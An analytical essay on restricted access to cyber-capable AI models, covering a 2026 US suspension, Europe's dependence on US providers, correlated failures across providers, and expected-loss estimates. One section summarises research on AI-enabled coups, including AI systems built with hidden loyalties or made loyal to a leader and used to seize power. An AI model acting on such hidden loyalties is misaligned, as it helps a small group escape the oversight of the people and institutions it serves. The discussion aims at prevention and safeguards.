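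Government influence over the lists continued after June. On 1 October Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said that access to the less restricted Anthropic model was still limited to organisations the US administration had vetted, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks*. Anthropic has since loosened this restriction, and only its top tier now involves a government review.

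### What the record cannot show about motive

Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. It wanted more limits on military use of its models, contract talks with the Pentagon broke down, and in March the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks, who now co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "got everyone really worried" about a cyber weapon. People familiar with the June talks told Wingrove and Metz that Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction. It is a problem if personal relations can speed up a product's return, even when nobody intends to punish anyone.

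Other facts make a vendetta less likely. The administration also restricted OpenAI two weeks later, although more gently and before release. Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer, stood to lose from a shutdown, so it is unlikely to have helped with a plan to damage the company. The government also restored access to both models once talks made progress.

None of these facts can settle the question, because each is compatible with both explanations. Observers can read the same record differently because they disagree about how carefully honest officials normally act in an emergency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts with a 20% suspicion that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, and thinks a punitive government would produce a record this poor 90% of the time. If they think an honest but hurried government would do so 60% of the time, their suspicion should rise only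 to 27%. If they think it would do so only 20% of the time, their suspicion should rise to 53%. The events of June cannot show which of these estimates is right.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the best available evidence of unequal treatment. If that model could find the same flaws without a bypass, officials had as much technical reason to restrict it, yet did not. But Anthropic made the comparison itself, and officials may have had other reasons. Outsiders would learn much more from the full directive, Amazon's report and the government's internal messages than from the public statements.

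### Dependence on a foreign government

Foreign users have much less recourse than American ones, who can at least lobby their own government and vote for a different one. Within days of the June suspension, Lagarde called it a reminder of Europe's "profound vulnerability", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, has drawn a similar lesson.

Lagarde developed the argument in *A new age of capital* (2026), a speech in Vienna on 14 September. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Europe must build own AI or risk getting cut off*, she described "an awkward choice". Europe can hold back from AI because it cannot protect its data, and give up the growth, or it can adopt AI quickly and come to depend on systems that others control. She estimated that fast adoption might raise productivity by up to 4% over a decade.

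Europe already depends heavily on foreign AI. US developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35, and France and Britain one each. The United States hosts 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe 5%. Lagarde expects AI to check goods at borders and clear bank payments within a few years. A foreign government could then threaten to withdraw it in a dispute about tariffs or digital taxes, leverage that she said "no trade partner has ever held over Europe".

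A threat to cut off access can work even if no one carries it out. Suppose a cut-off would cost Europe €200 billion, and its negotiators think there is a 10% chance that the United States would go through with it. The expected loss is €20 billion, so any concession that costs less than that is cheaper than refusing. If European alternatives reduced the loss from a cut-off to €50 billion, negotiators would refuse any concession that cost more than €5 billion. Lagarde makes this point when she claims that if Europe has its own AI, "the threat of being cut off loses its force".

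She asks only for models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run in European data centres. That is realistic for office work and many public services, but less so for cyber defence, where a weaker model may miss a flaw that an attacker's better model finds. However, an open model matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits within about five months, so a European host could probably offer a model a few months behind the best. It would be a poor substitute while chosen defenders have a head start, but would become a good one once that period ends.

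There are also reasons to doubt the threat. Cutting off an ally would cost American companies revenue and give every other customer a reason to look elsewhere. Lagarde conceded in October that the June suspension did no visible damage to the financial system (Bentzien 2026, *EZB/Lagarde*). But she added that AI use was still at an early stage, and that losing access could threaten financial stability once most institutions relied on a few models to find weaknesses in their systems. In the same speech, she said that control of access had been a hypothetical question until the summer (Boursorama, *IA : Lagarde appelle l'Europe à développer ses propres capacités technologiques*).

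In November, Lagarde acknowledged that Europe would be investing now against a threat that might never materialise, but insisted that the cost of inaction was real (Interfax's *Лагард призвала Европу противодействовать угрозам до того, как они станут реальностью*). Her proposal works like insurance. A fallback that cost €6 billion a year and reduced the loss from a cut-off by €150 billion would pay for itself if the chance of a cut-off were above 4% a year. Europe would also benefit from any concession it no longer had to make. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance of a cut-off, and one suspension in a single summer is too little evidence for an estimate.

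European control would also not solve the problem of political capture within Europe. A national government that owned the model could cut off its domestic critics as easily as the US government could cut off the EU.

### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

A more distant worry is that exclusive access to much stronger AI could help a small group take over a state, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues. People who want to seize power illegally have always needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, the plotters would no longer need their cooperation.

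Davidson and colleagues identify three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace human staff with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is exceptionally good at tasks such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Restricted access is most relevant to the third.

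The argument is roughly that restricting access could help a few people seize power. Very few organisations can develop frontier AI, and each has a small leadership. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals. Its executives, or the officials who supervise it, could then cite security as a reason to keep the strongest systems to themselves. They could use those systems to design weapons without engineers who might raise the alarm, or to hack the automated weapons a state already has. They would not need to defeat the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a small force when the rest did not intervene.

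Present models are far from this. Mythos can write exploits, but people still command armies and run ministries. About 200 organisations had access to it by June, including competing companies, which would make a plot harder to keep secret. The concern is that developers and governments are getting used to security restrictions that a later leader could exploit with a much stronger model.

One objection is that no group can stay ahead for long if rivals catch up in five months. But a coup may need only days, and according to the theory, the gap will grow when AI speeds up its own development. The gap in hacking has recently shrunk, according to the AISI tests, which is evidence against that prediction so far. But we can infer little from it about what would happen after AI had taken over most research.

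Another objection is that a developer's own leaders have the strongest model before any outsider, whatever the access policy. Wider release cannot prevent this, but it can shorten their head start and give outsiders a comparable tool for detecting and resisting misuse. It would also give the model to criminals and hostile states, so a policy meant to prevent a coup could increase the number of ordinary attacks.

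Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most dangerous capabilities among several independent bodies, auditing models for hidden loyalties, and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. They do not ask for unrestricted publication, and their recommendations are compatible with defender-first access if the chosen defenders answer to different authorities. Fifty agencies under one president would offer less protection than ten organisations that included a court, a legislature's technical staff and an allied government.

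The argument rests on forecasts and historical analogy, since nobody has attempted such a coup. It gives a reason to prefer some access lists to others, but a government cannot use it to decide how much present security to give up for protection against a risk of unknown size.

### Remedies

A statute would do the most to fix the problems seen in June. It could define the models it covers, require written reasons, set a maximum period and give companies a right to challenge an order. Because it would apply to every developer, officials would also find it harder to single one out. But legislators may use vague terms such as "national security risk", which would leave officials as free as before. A more detailed law could be out of date within a year.

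Having several gatekeepers could limit the damage when one abuses its power or makes a mistake. The effect depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose three bodies review each applicant, and each refuses 10% of legitimate defenders and admits 10% of attackers, independently of the others.

| Rule | Defenders wrongly refused | Attackers wrongly admitted |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper alone | 10% | 10% |
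| Any one of three can admit | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three gatekeepers reduces both errors. The most obvious version, in which an applicant can try one provider after another, excludes few legitimate defenders but admits the most attackers. Anthropic's top tier could resemble the last row, with two gatekeepers instead of three. If either the company or the government can veto an applicant, the same error rates would exclude 19% of legitimate defenders and admit 1% of attackers.

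These results do not hold if the gatekeepers are not independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are separate companies, but all three answer to the US government, which restricted two of them within two weeks in June. Independence would require a gatekeeper with a comparable model in another country, or one inside the United States that the president could not dismiss.

An independent appeal would address the problem of secret evidence, because a judge or panel with security clearance could examine what officials know without publishing it. Britain already uses security-cleared lawyers to challenge secret evidence in some immigration cases. Such a panel might have told Anthropic whether the directive rested on more than a narrow jailbreak. But appeals take time, and 18 days is fast even for urgent litigation, so the panel would need the power to restore access while it considered the case.

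Guaranteed notice before access ends would let a hospital or bank finish a scan, save its findings and move to another model. It is a bad idea when the danger is immediate, because a month's notice would give attackers another month to use a jailbreak. Giving notice to verified defenders is less risky, because a jailbreak of Fable, the public model, gives no reason to suspect an organisation that already has Mythos. Officials could have shut down Fable at once and given ENISA and similar users time to prepare. Suspicion that a particular member is working for China would justify cutting off that member immediately.

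A short emergency power could combine these remedies. Officials could suspend a model without notice, but the suspension would lapse after 14 days unless an independent panel upheld it. If this rule had applied in June, the deadline would have been June 26, the day Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for its chosen partners. By then, the government would have had to justify Fable 5's continued suspension to the panel or let the model return.

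The same standards can apply to providers. Anthropic, for example, can withdraw members' access at its discretion, with no fixed period and no outside decision-maker. A law that constrained only the government would leave this power intact, and officials who wanted a customer removed could ask the provider to use it.

American remedies might not help foreign defenders, who may have no standing before the panel. In October, Lagarde hoped for international cooperation to keep the most advanced models out of the wrong hands while preserving access for defenders of critical infrastructure. An agreement between allies could give an agency like ENISA the same notice and right of appeal as an American agency. Europe would still want a fallback model of its own, because the agreement would depend on the American government honoring it.

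## Failures that hit every user at once

A hosted model can also fail its users when nobody has broken into the provider and no government has intervened. If many defenders rely on the same model, they can all lose protection together. These correlated failures take three forms:

- **Loss of service.** Users cannot reach the model. Its servers may have broken down, the provider may have paused it over a safety concern, or a government may have forced its withdrawal, as in June 2026.
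- **Shared error.** The model works, but it misses the same flaw or suggests the same bad fix for every defender.
- **Cascade.** One failure causes another. If a provider goes down, for example, its customers may overload a competitor.

Users notice a loss of service within minutes, but a shared error, whether accidental or planted by an intruder, can stay hidden until an attacker exploits it.

### Why correlation matters

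Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to defend their networks, and each defence has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one hospital a year loses its defence, whether the defences fail for unrelated reasons or all depend on one model that fails for everybody.

Failures can do much more harm when they happen at the same time than when they happen separately. If one hospital has to close its emergency department, its neighbours can take the patients, but not if they have closed too. In a simple model, harm equals the square of the number that fail at once, so one failure does 1 unit of harm and 100 simultaneous failures do 10,000.

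If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of failing, and harm equals the square of the number that fail, the expected harm depends on whether they fail together. If they fail independently, it is the variance of the number failing plus the square of the average, or 0.99 + 1², which is about 2 units. If they share a model and all fail at once, there is a 1% chance of 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm is 100 units. Sharing a model therefore makes the expected harm about 50 times as large, although the average number of failures is the same.

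This result depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm were proportional to that number, the expected harm would be 1 unit under both arrangements. If a single failure were enough for a disaster, for example because every hospital held the same secret, independent failures would be worse, because the chance of at least one would be 63% a year, compared with 1% for the shared model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) urge similar caution about decisions such as hiring and lending, arguing that a quick comparison with crop failure is not enough to show that relying on one algorithm is bad.

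### The beta-factor model

Most systems share some failures with others and have some of their own. Reliability engineers call the shared ones common-cause failures, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines as multiple failures "from shared root causes". *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling them to a 1975 US reactor safety study. Nuclear engineers needed to model these failures because a shared cause can disable a machine and its backup together.

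The simplest method is the beta-factor model. It attributes a share β of a component's failures to common causes and the remaining 1 − β to independent ones (ReliaSoft, *The Beta Factor Method*). The table applies the model to the 100 hospitals, each still with a 1% chance of failure.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 units |
| 1% | 3 units |
| 10% | 12 units |
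| 50% | 51 units |
| 100% | 100 units |

Even if only 1% of failures have a common cause, expected harm rises by half. If 10% do, shared failures account for most of the expected harm.

In the model, a common cause disables every component at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* points out, whereas many real outages are partial. β is also hard to know. Engineers can estimate it for industrial equipment from a checklist about design and operation, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. Any value for AI models used in cyber defence is still a guess.

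### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known recent failure of this kind began on 19 July 2024, when the US firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows computers. According to ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses*, a memory error in the update affected a driver, a program that works closely with the operating system. Computers around the world crashed. Gorelick (2024) wrote that the incident lasted days, grounded planes and closed businesses.

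Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* that the update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The true number was higher, because Microsoft counted only customers who shared their crash reports.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) put the direct loss from the CrowdStrike update at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The average loss was $44 million per company, but manufacturers lost about $6 million each and airlines $143 million. Insurance would cover no more than 10% to 20% of the total. Neowin reported that Parametrix's chief executive put the worldwide loss at up to $15 billion. These figures are rough, and Parametrix, which sells outage insurance, published the US estimate five days after the update.

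So few machines could do so much damage because large organisations that many people depend on were using them. According to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), the outage affected every airline in the Fortune 500. A short list of approved defenders carries a similar risk, since providers choose many of them because others depend on them.

CrowdStrike's software ran on customers' own machines and could stop those machines from working, whereas a bank that uses a hosted model to search its code can keep serving customers when the model is down. AI systems that can change live networks or install patches without waiting for a person are more like CrowdStrike's software.

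### Outages of AI services

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. Outages are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, OpenAI a routing error, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. OpenAI fixed the routing error in about half an hour, while some Grok services were down for three and a half hours.

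The three faults may have been unrelated, and nobody has confirmed a common cause. But SpaceXAI also apologised to its "compute partners", so a fault in its computing centre can affect other companies.

Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, also had problems that morning, which it attributed to the failures of Grok and Claude, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Using two providers had not protected it, because both were down.

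Cascades can also spread between competitors. Suppose three providers each run at 80% of capacity. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, demand on each rises to 120% of capacity, and they may fail as well. Each provider would normally have to run at no more than two thirds of capacity to absorb the extra customers, which means paying for expensive chips that often sit idle.

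Approved users do not necessarily get more reliable service. On 23 November, errors affected the restricted Mythos 5.2 along with Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's less capable models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded 78 minutes of trouble, although Anthropic announced a fix after 18 minutes.

### Searching for flaws and stopping attacks

An outage of this length does little harm to someone searching code for flaws. Glasswing members typically took about 110 days to repair a flaw, so finding one a day late lengthens the exposure by less than 1%. An 18-day withdrawal like the one in June matters more, because it would use up about an eighth of a four-to-five-month head start.

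A system that detects intruders and disconnects infected machines has to work during an attack, but a short outage at a random moment is unlikely to coincide with one. If 100 hospitals each face one serious intrusion a year, the expected number of intrusions across all of them during a 78-minute outage is about 0.015.

Such failures are dangerous because attackers can wait for one before they strike. Anthropic's public status page listed Mythos 5.2 among the affected models during the incident. If five attackers already had access to one hospital each and waited for such a notice, five hospitals would face an intrusion without their usual defence, more than 300 times the number expected by chance. The approved programmes are so far mainly for finding flaws, testing systems and investigating incidents, but the risk would grow if members used these models to respond to attacks without a working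 fallback.

### Do different models miss the same flaws?

Buying a second model protects a defender from the first model's mistakes only if the second makes different ones. If three models each find 75% of the flaws in a program and their misses are unrelated, together they will find 98%.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on code changes that had introduced known vulnerabilities. The four best agents, which used models from four different companies, each found about three in four. The top three together found about nine in ten, a large improvement, but fewer than they would have found if their misses were independent. All eight together found only one more vulnerability than the top four did.

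A better model can also be more useful than a different one. In the same test, GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that the older GPT-5.6 Sol missed, and missed only four that the older model found.

*PROBE* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same code and compared its findings with those of other models. The other models found only 5% of the bugs that Luna missed every time, but 87% of those it found every time. The agents also agreed with one another much more than with human maintainers. In a typical category, the share of bugs that one Luna run recovered from another run was about six times the share it recovered from the human reference set. Human reviewers are therefore a good source of independent checks, but also the scarcest.

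Models differ more at writing exploits. In *ExploitGym* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exploited 91 targets, but only Mythos Preview exploited another 56, and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 26. A tester with access to both models could therefore demonstrate more attacks than a tester with only one.

There is less evidence that different models can repair different vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) tested 14 models on 56 vulnerabilities, and just two were fixed by only one model. Those models were much weaker than today's, so the result may no longer hold.

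#### Evidence from other tasks

Larger studies outside security also find that models tend to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program. In the repeat, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and each ran on a million test cases.

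In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. They combined several solutions by majority vote and compared the gain in reliability with the gain they would have seen if errors were independent.

| Study and measure | If errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
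| Kim and colleagues, two wrong models give the same answer (71 models) | 33% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, the same measure (349 models) | 13% | 42% |
| Ron and colleagues, test cases on which at least two programs fail | 115 | 429 |
| Nogueira and colleagues, gain from a vote of five programs | 100% | 44% |
| Nogueira and colleagues, gain when one model wrote them all | 100% | Under 30% |

Redundancy still helps. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, a majority vote of three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million cases.

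Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found the same pattern when seven models traded in 64 simulated market situations. For N models whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, they give the variance of the average error as:

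variance = (1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding models shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In their data, even an unlimited number of models would have cut the variance only from 0.021 to 0.010. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but a small effect could easily have gone undetected with only seven models. Kim and colleagues, who tested many more, found that models from the same company made more similar errors.

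Ross and colleagues also show that similarity among AI traders is useful when their information is accurate, because they move prices closer to the true value. When all of them read the same misleading commentary, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline. Similarly, a model that is good at finding one kind of flaw helps all its users find flaws of that kind, but anything that misleads the model can mislead all of them.

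#### An objection to these measurements

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that the measured excess of agreement between models can almost disappear when analysts change their definition of independence. One reason is that some problems are hard for every model. Suppose 10% of flaws are hard, and two models each miss 82% of the hard flaws and 2% of the easy ones. Each model then misses 10% of all flaws. If the models err independently on each flaw, the share that both miss is 6.8%, not the 1% given by multiplying their overall miss rates.

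This is a good objection to blaming the whole overlap on similar training. It does not help the defender, who remains exposed to 6.8% of the flaws whatever the reason. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula that includes this effect, for a model that writes code and another that checks it:

chance that a flaw escapes = (average flaw rate × average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the second model tends to miss the same flaws that the first tends to create. Ghanem recommends measuring this overlap directly for each pair of models, because two vendors may have trained their models on much the same public code.

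### What a fallback can do

A second provider is the most obvious protection against outages. Suppose each provider is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If 10% of outages have a common cause, both will be down together for about nine and a half hours. That is still much less than 88 hours, but about 11 times as long as a defender who assumed independence might have expected.

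The benefit of using several models to find flaws also depends on how the defender combines their answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote would be a similar mistake in a search for flaws, because it would discard a flaw that only one model found, and a tester can often confirm such a flaw by triggering it. This method is harder to use for deciding whether a patch is safe, because no single test can prove that it is.

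Defenders have a harder time arranging a second provider when the list of approved models is short. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google vet applicants separately, and Anthropic's review for Red Team Access takes more than two weeks, so a defender must get approval long before an outage. Even if a defender has approval from two providers, a US government order could cut off both. Anthropic's public model is a poor backup for Mythos because the two share weights and failed together in November.

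A local open model avoids most of these problems. It still works when the provider or the internet connection fails, and Hugging Face relied on one after the July break-in. However, the hardware costs money, and open models are some months behind the best restricted ones. If Graphistry's researchers are right that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of American models, GLM-5.2 may also share some of those models' blind spots.

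Tools that do not learn from examples provide more variety. Ghanem suggests fixed-rule code analysers and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. Each covers only some kinds of flaws, and a proof does not help if the specification is wrong.

Defenders also need to practice using any fallback. TechRadar's *Your data is in Europe. Your technology still isn’t sovereign* argues that a company whose only exit plan is an untested document could not keep working if its provider disappeared. A hospital could test its fallback by switching off the main model for a day and seeing whether staff can still investigate an alert.

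Staged updates limit the harm from a bad release. If one of the 100 hospitals receives an update first and its systems crash, the supplier can halt the release before it reaches the other 99, which keeps the harm to 1 unit instead of 10,000. But attackers now exploit some flaws within a day of disclosure, so a security patch that takes two days to reach everyone leaves the last users exposed. Staging also does little about shared blind spots, because a model that misses a flaw causes no crash to alert the supplier.

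A provider can also stage changes to the model by moving a few users to the new version while keeping the old one available. This is harder when few organisations have access. In a programme with 50 members, a single test organisation is 2% of the membership, and it may be a bank or a power company.

### Concentration in open markets

Supporters of restricted access can reply that customers also rely on the same few providers when anyone can buy. Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic's Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) describes a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey of 350 financial firms, more than 140 AI vendors and 130 public authorities. It found that 76% of the industry relied on OpenAI. If 76 of 100 firms lost their defences together, the harm on the squared scale would be 5,776 units, more than half the harm if all 100 did. However, firms that rely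 on OpenAI may use it for anything from drafting letters to clearing payments, and many of them probably use other providers too.

Financial regulators were worried about dependence on a few AI suppliers before anyone restricted Mythos. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, warned that a small number of companies supply the chips, cloud services and trained models for generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*. Seers (2026) reports in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that dependence on a few technology providers could undermine confidence across the system.

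The US Federal Reserve is concerned about shared behaviour as well as outages. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports a November warning from the Fed that traders using similar models could all buy or sell together and worsen market stress.

South African regulators have suggested a category of "systemically important" AI providers, modelled on the rules for the largest banks. Head Topics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance* reports that their discussion paper of 1 December cited the CrowdStrike outage as a warning. Such rules would require better information than most authorities have. In the Cambridge survey, only 24% of authorities collected data on how the financial industry uses AI.

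Broad access therefore makes variety easier to achieve but does not guarantee it. If the 100 hospitals were split equally among four providers that failed independently, expected harm would fall from 100 units to about 26. In an open market, a hospital could use a different provider by opening another account, but with restricted models, its options depend on how many providers approve it.

Providers could reduce this disadvantage by accepting one another's checks, so that a defender approved by one provider would have standby accounts with the others. But an attacker who deceived one provider would then have access to every provider's model.

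## Estimating the losses

A closed list, verified access and open weights cause different kinds of harm, so comparing them in numbers requires a common scale. The usual one is expected loss, which multiplies the size of each possible loss by its probability and adds up the results. For one arrangement over one year:

total expected loss = M + C + P + F + X

M is the harm attackers do with the model. C is the harm from provider compromise, P from political cut-offs and F from correlated failures. X is the harm defenders suffer from having no access or only weaker access.

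### The same alternative for every term

Much of the harm from hacking would happen whatever the provider did. Suppose ransomware already does hospitals 100 units of harm a year, and releasing a model would raise that to 110. The release would then cause only the extra 10 units. An analyst who counted all 110 under open weights, but only the added harm under a closed list, would overstate the harm from open weights by 100 units.

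A convenient alternative to compare against is an imaginary ideal in which every defender can use the model, no attacker can, and the service never fails. Every real arrangement falls short of this ideal, so all five terms are positive. Comparing against a different alternative would change every total by the same amount, so the ranking would stay the same. But analysts have to update the alternative as open models improve, because attackers can then do more without the restricted model and M shrinks.

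The terms also overlap. If someone steals the weights and uses them against a hospital, the harm could count as misuse or as provider compromise. A government order that cuts off every bank at once is both a political cut-off and a correlated failure. If an attacker uses the model against a utility that has no access to it, the same loss could appear in both M and X, because either keeping the model from the attacker or giving it to the utility might have prevented the attack.

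Assigning each loss to its earliest cause can avoid double counting. Harm that follows a theft then goes in C, and harm that follows a government order goes in P. M covers other attacks made with the model. X covers only attacks made without the model that the victim could have prevented by using it.

### A published estimate

The closest published comparison of access arrangements is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each of ten kinds of attack, they multiplied the number of extra attempts that AI makes possible by the chance of success and the harm per success. For ransomware against large companies, they assumed 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of the extra 5,000 attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year.

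Estimated losses from a model as capable as Mythos Preview totaled $67.9 billion a year if anyone could use it through a provider. The harm was then multiplied by an exposure factor for each kind of access.

| Access | Added misuse per year |
|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public, hosted | $67.9 billion |
| Public, hosted, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Verified users only | $0.32 billion |
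| Developer's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion |

The gap between open weights and verified access is more than 400-fold, but it comes mostly from the exposure factors, which are the researchers' own judgements. They assumed that verification removes 99.9% of the exposure to the least skilled attackers and 91% of the exposure to the most capable states. No provider has published the measurements needed to test these assumptions, such as how often impostors pass its identity checks.

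The estimate covers only the M term in the loss equation. Anterola and colleagues set the benefit to defenders at zero, so wider access could only look worse. They acknowledge this and show that the figure for public access would fall to $30.7 billion if defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from low-skilled attacks. The figures also scale with an estimate of worldwide cybercrime losses, which is $500 billion a year with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

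Their firmest conclusion is that unrestricted hosted access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year at every point in that range. They treat the figure for verified access as a target for auditors. To bring the harm below $1 billion a year, a provider would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

### Event trees

An event tree breaks a rare accident into steps and gives each step a probability, given that the earlier ones have happened. It suits provider compromise because analysts may know something about the separate steps even if nobody has seen the whole sequence.

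Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 50% chance of making a serious attempt on a provider's weights in a given year. If it does, it has a 40% chance of getting into the network, then a 30% chance of reaching the weights, then a 25% chance of copying them out before anyone notices. The yearly chance of theft is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5%. Partial intrusions matter too, because an intruder who never reaches the weights may still find a list of unpatched flaws.

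Errors multiply along the tree, so if each of the four probabilities were really one and a half times as high, the chance of theft would be 7.6%, about five times the first estimate. Anterola and colleagues found a similar problem when they multiplied estimates for the separate steps of a company break-in. They got an 8.4% chance of success, but Mythos Preview had completed six of ten runs (60%) on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. They used the 60% and flagged the sevenfold difference as unresolved. With 8.4%, their $12 billion estimate for ransomware would have been $1.7 billion.

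Neither figure measures success against a defended company. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the step estimates came from a study of a different kind of attack.

An analyst can also leave a whole route out of an event tree. If the provider in the example faces a separate 2% chance that an insider copies the weights, the total is 1 − 0.985 × 0.98, or 3.5%, more than double the original 1.5%. Before April 2026, an analyst who drew a tree of Anthropic's own network would have missed the route through a vendor's platform that let outsiders use Mythos Preview.

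### Reference classes and short records

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the next one to help predict it. Using one requires a count of events and a count of opportunities for them to occur, such as the number of companies multiplied by the number of years.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. When something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/n. If five developers had each held valuable weights for four years, that would be 20 company-years, and the limit would be 15% per company per year. The risk could therefore be serious even if no theft has occurred. Some thefts may also have been kept secret by the thieves.

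An estimate can depend more on which class of events is counted than on the arithmetic. Counting only thefts of model weights gives zero cases, but counting any unauthorised use of a restricted model gives at least one, because of the April incident. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) argues that AI catastrophes have too little loss history to fit a model directly, so analysts have to use data on cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates. Each of these only partly resembles an AI failure.

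The US government is known to have ordered one suspension of hosted frontier models, in June, during the roughly eight months from April to early December 2026. That is a rate of 1.5 a year, but a single event allows only a rough estimate. If such orders arrive independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 8.4 a year, or from one suspension every 26 years to one every six weeks.

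At the low end of the interval, the chance of at least one order in eight months would have been only 2.5%, and at the high end, the chance of at most one would have been the same. The interval narrows slowly with more time. Six orders in four years would be the same average rate, but the interval would still run from 0.55 to 3.3 orders a year. The calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful because the June order may have set a precedent or made officials more cautious.

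A low yearly risk adds up the longer a restriction lasts. If the chance of an event is 5% each year, the chance of at least one is about 23% over five years (1 − 0.95^5) and about 40% over ten.

### Structured expert judgement

When records are this sparse, analysts often ask experts for estimates. In a structured process, each expert privately gives a best estimate, a range and reasons, then discusses them with the others and revises them.

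*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this process to ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part. They estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined their answers by repeatedly drawing a random value from an expert's range for each input and calculating the yearly loss.

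The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Because the inputs are multiplied together, two experts who differ by a factor of two on each of four inputs, always in the same direction, reach totals that differ by a factor of 16. The experts' confidence was not a reliable guide either. Some whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges to reflect this, but others were about as confident as everyone else. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the stated figure for attacks without it.

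Because the process takes long, Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. For the others, they gave a language model five expert personas and asked it for estimates. On the scenario both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

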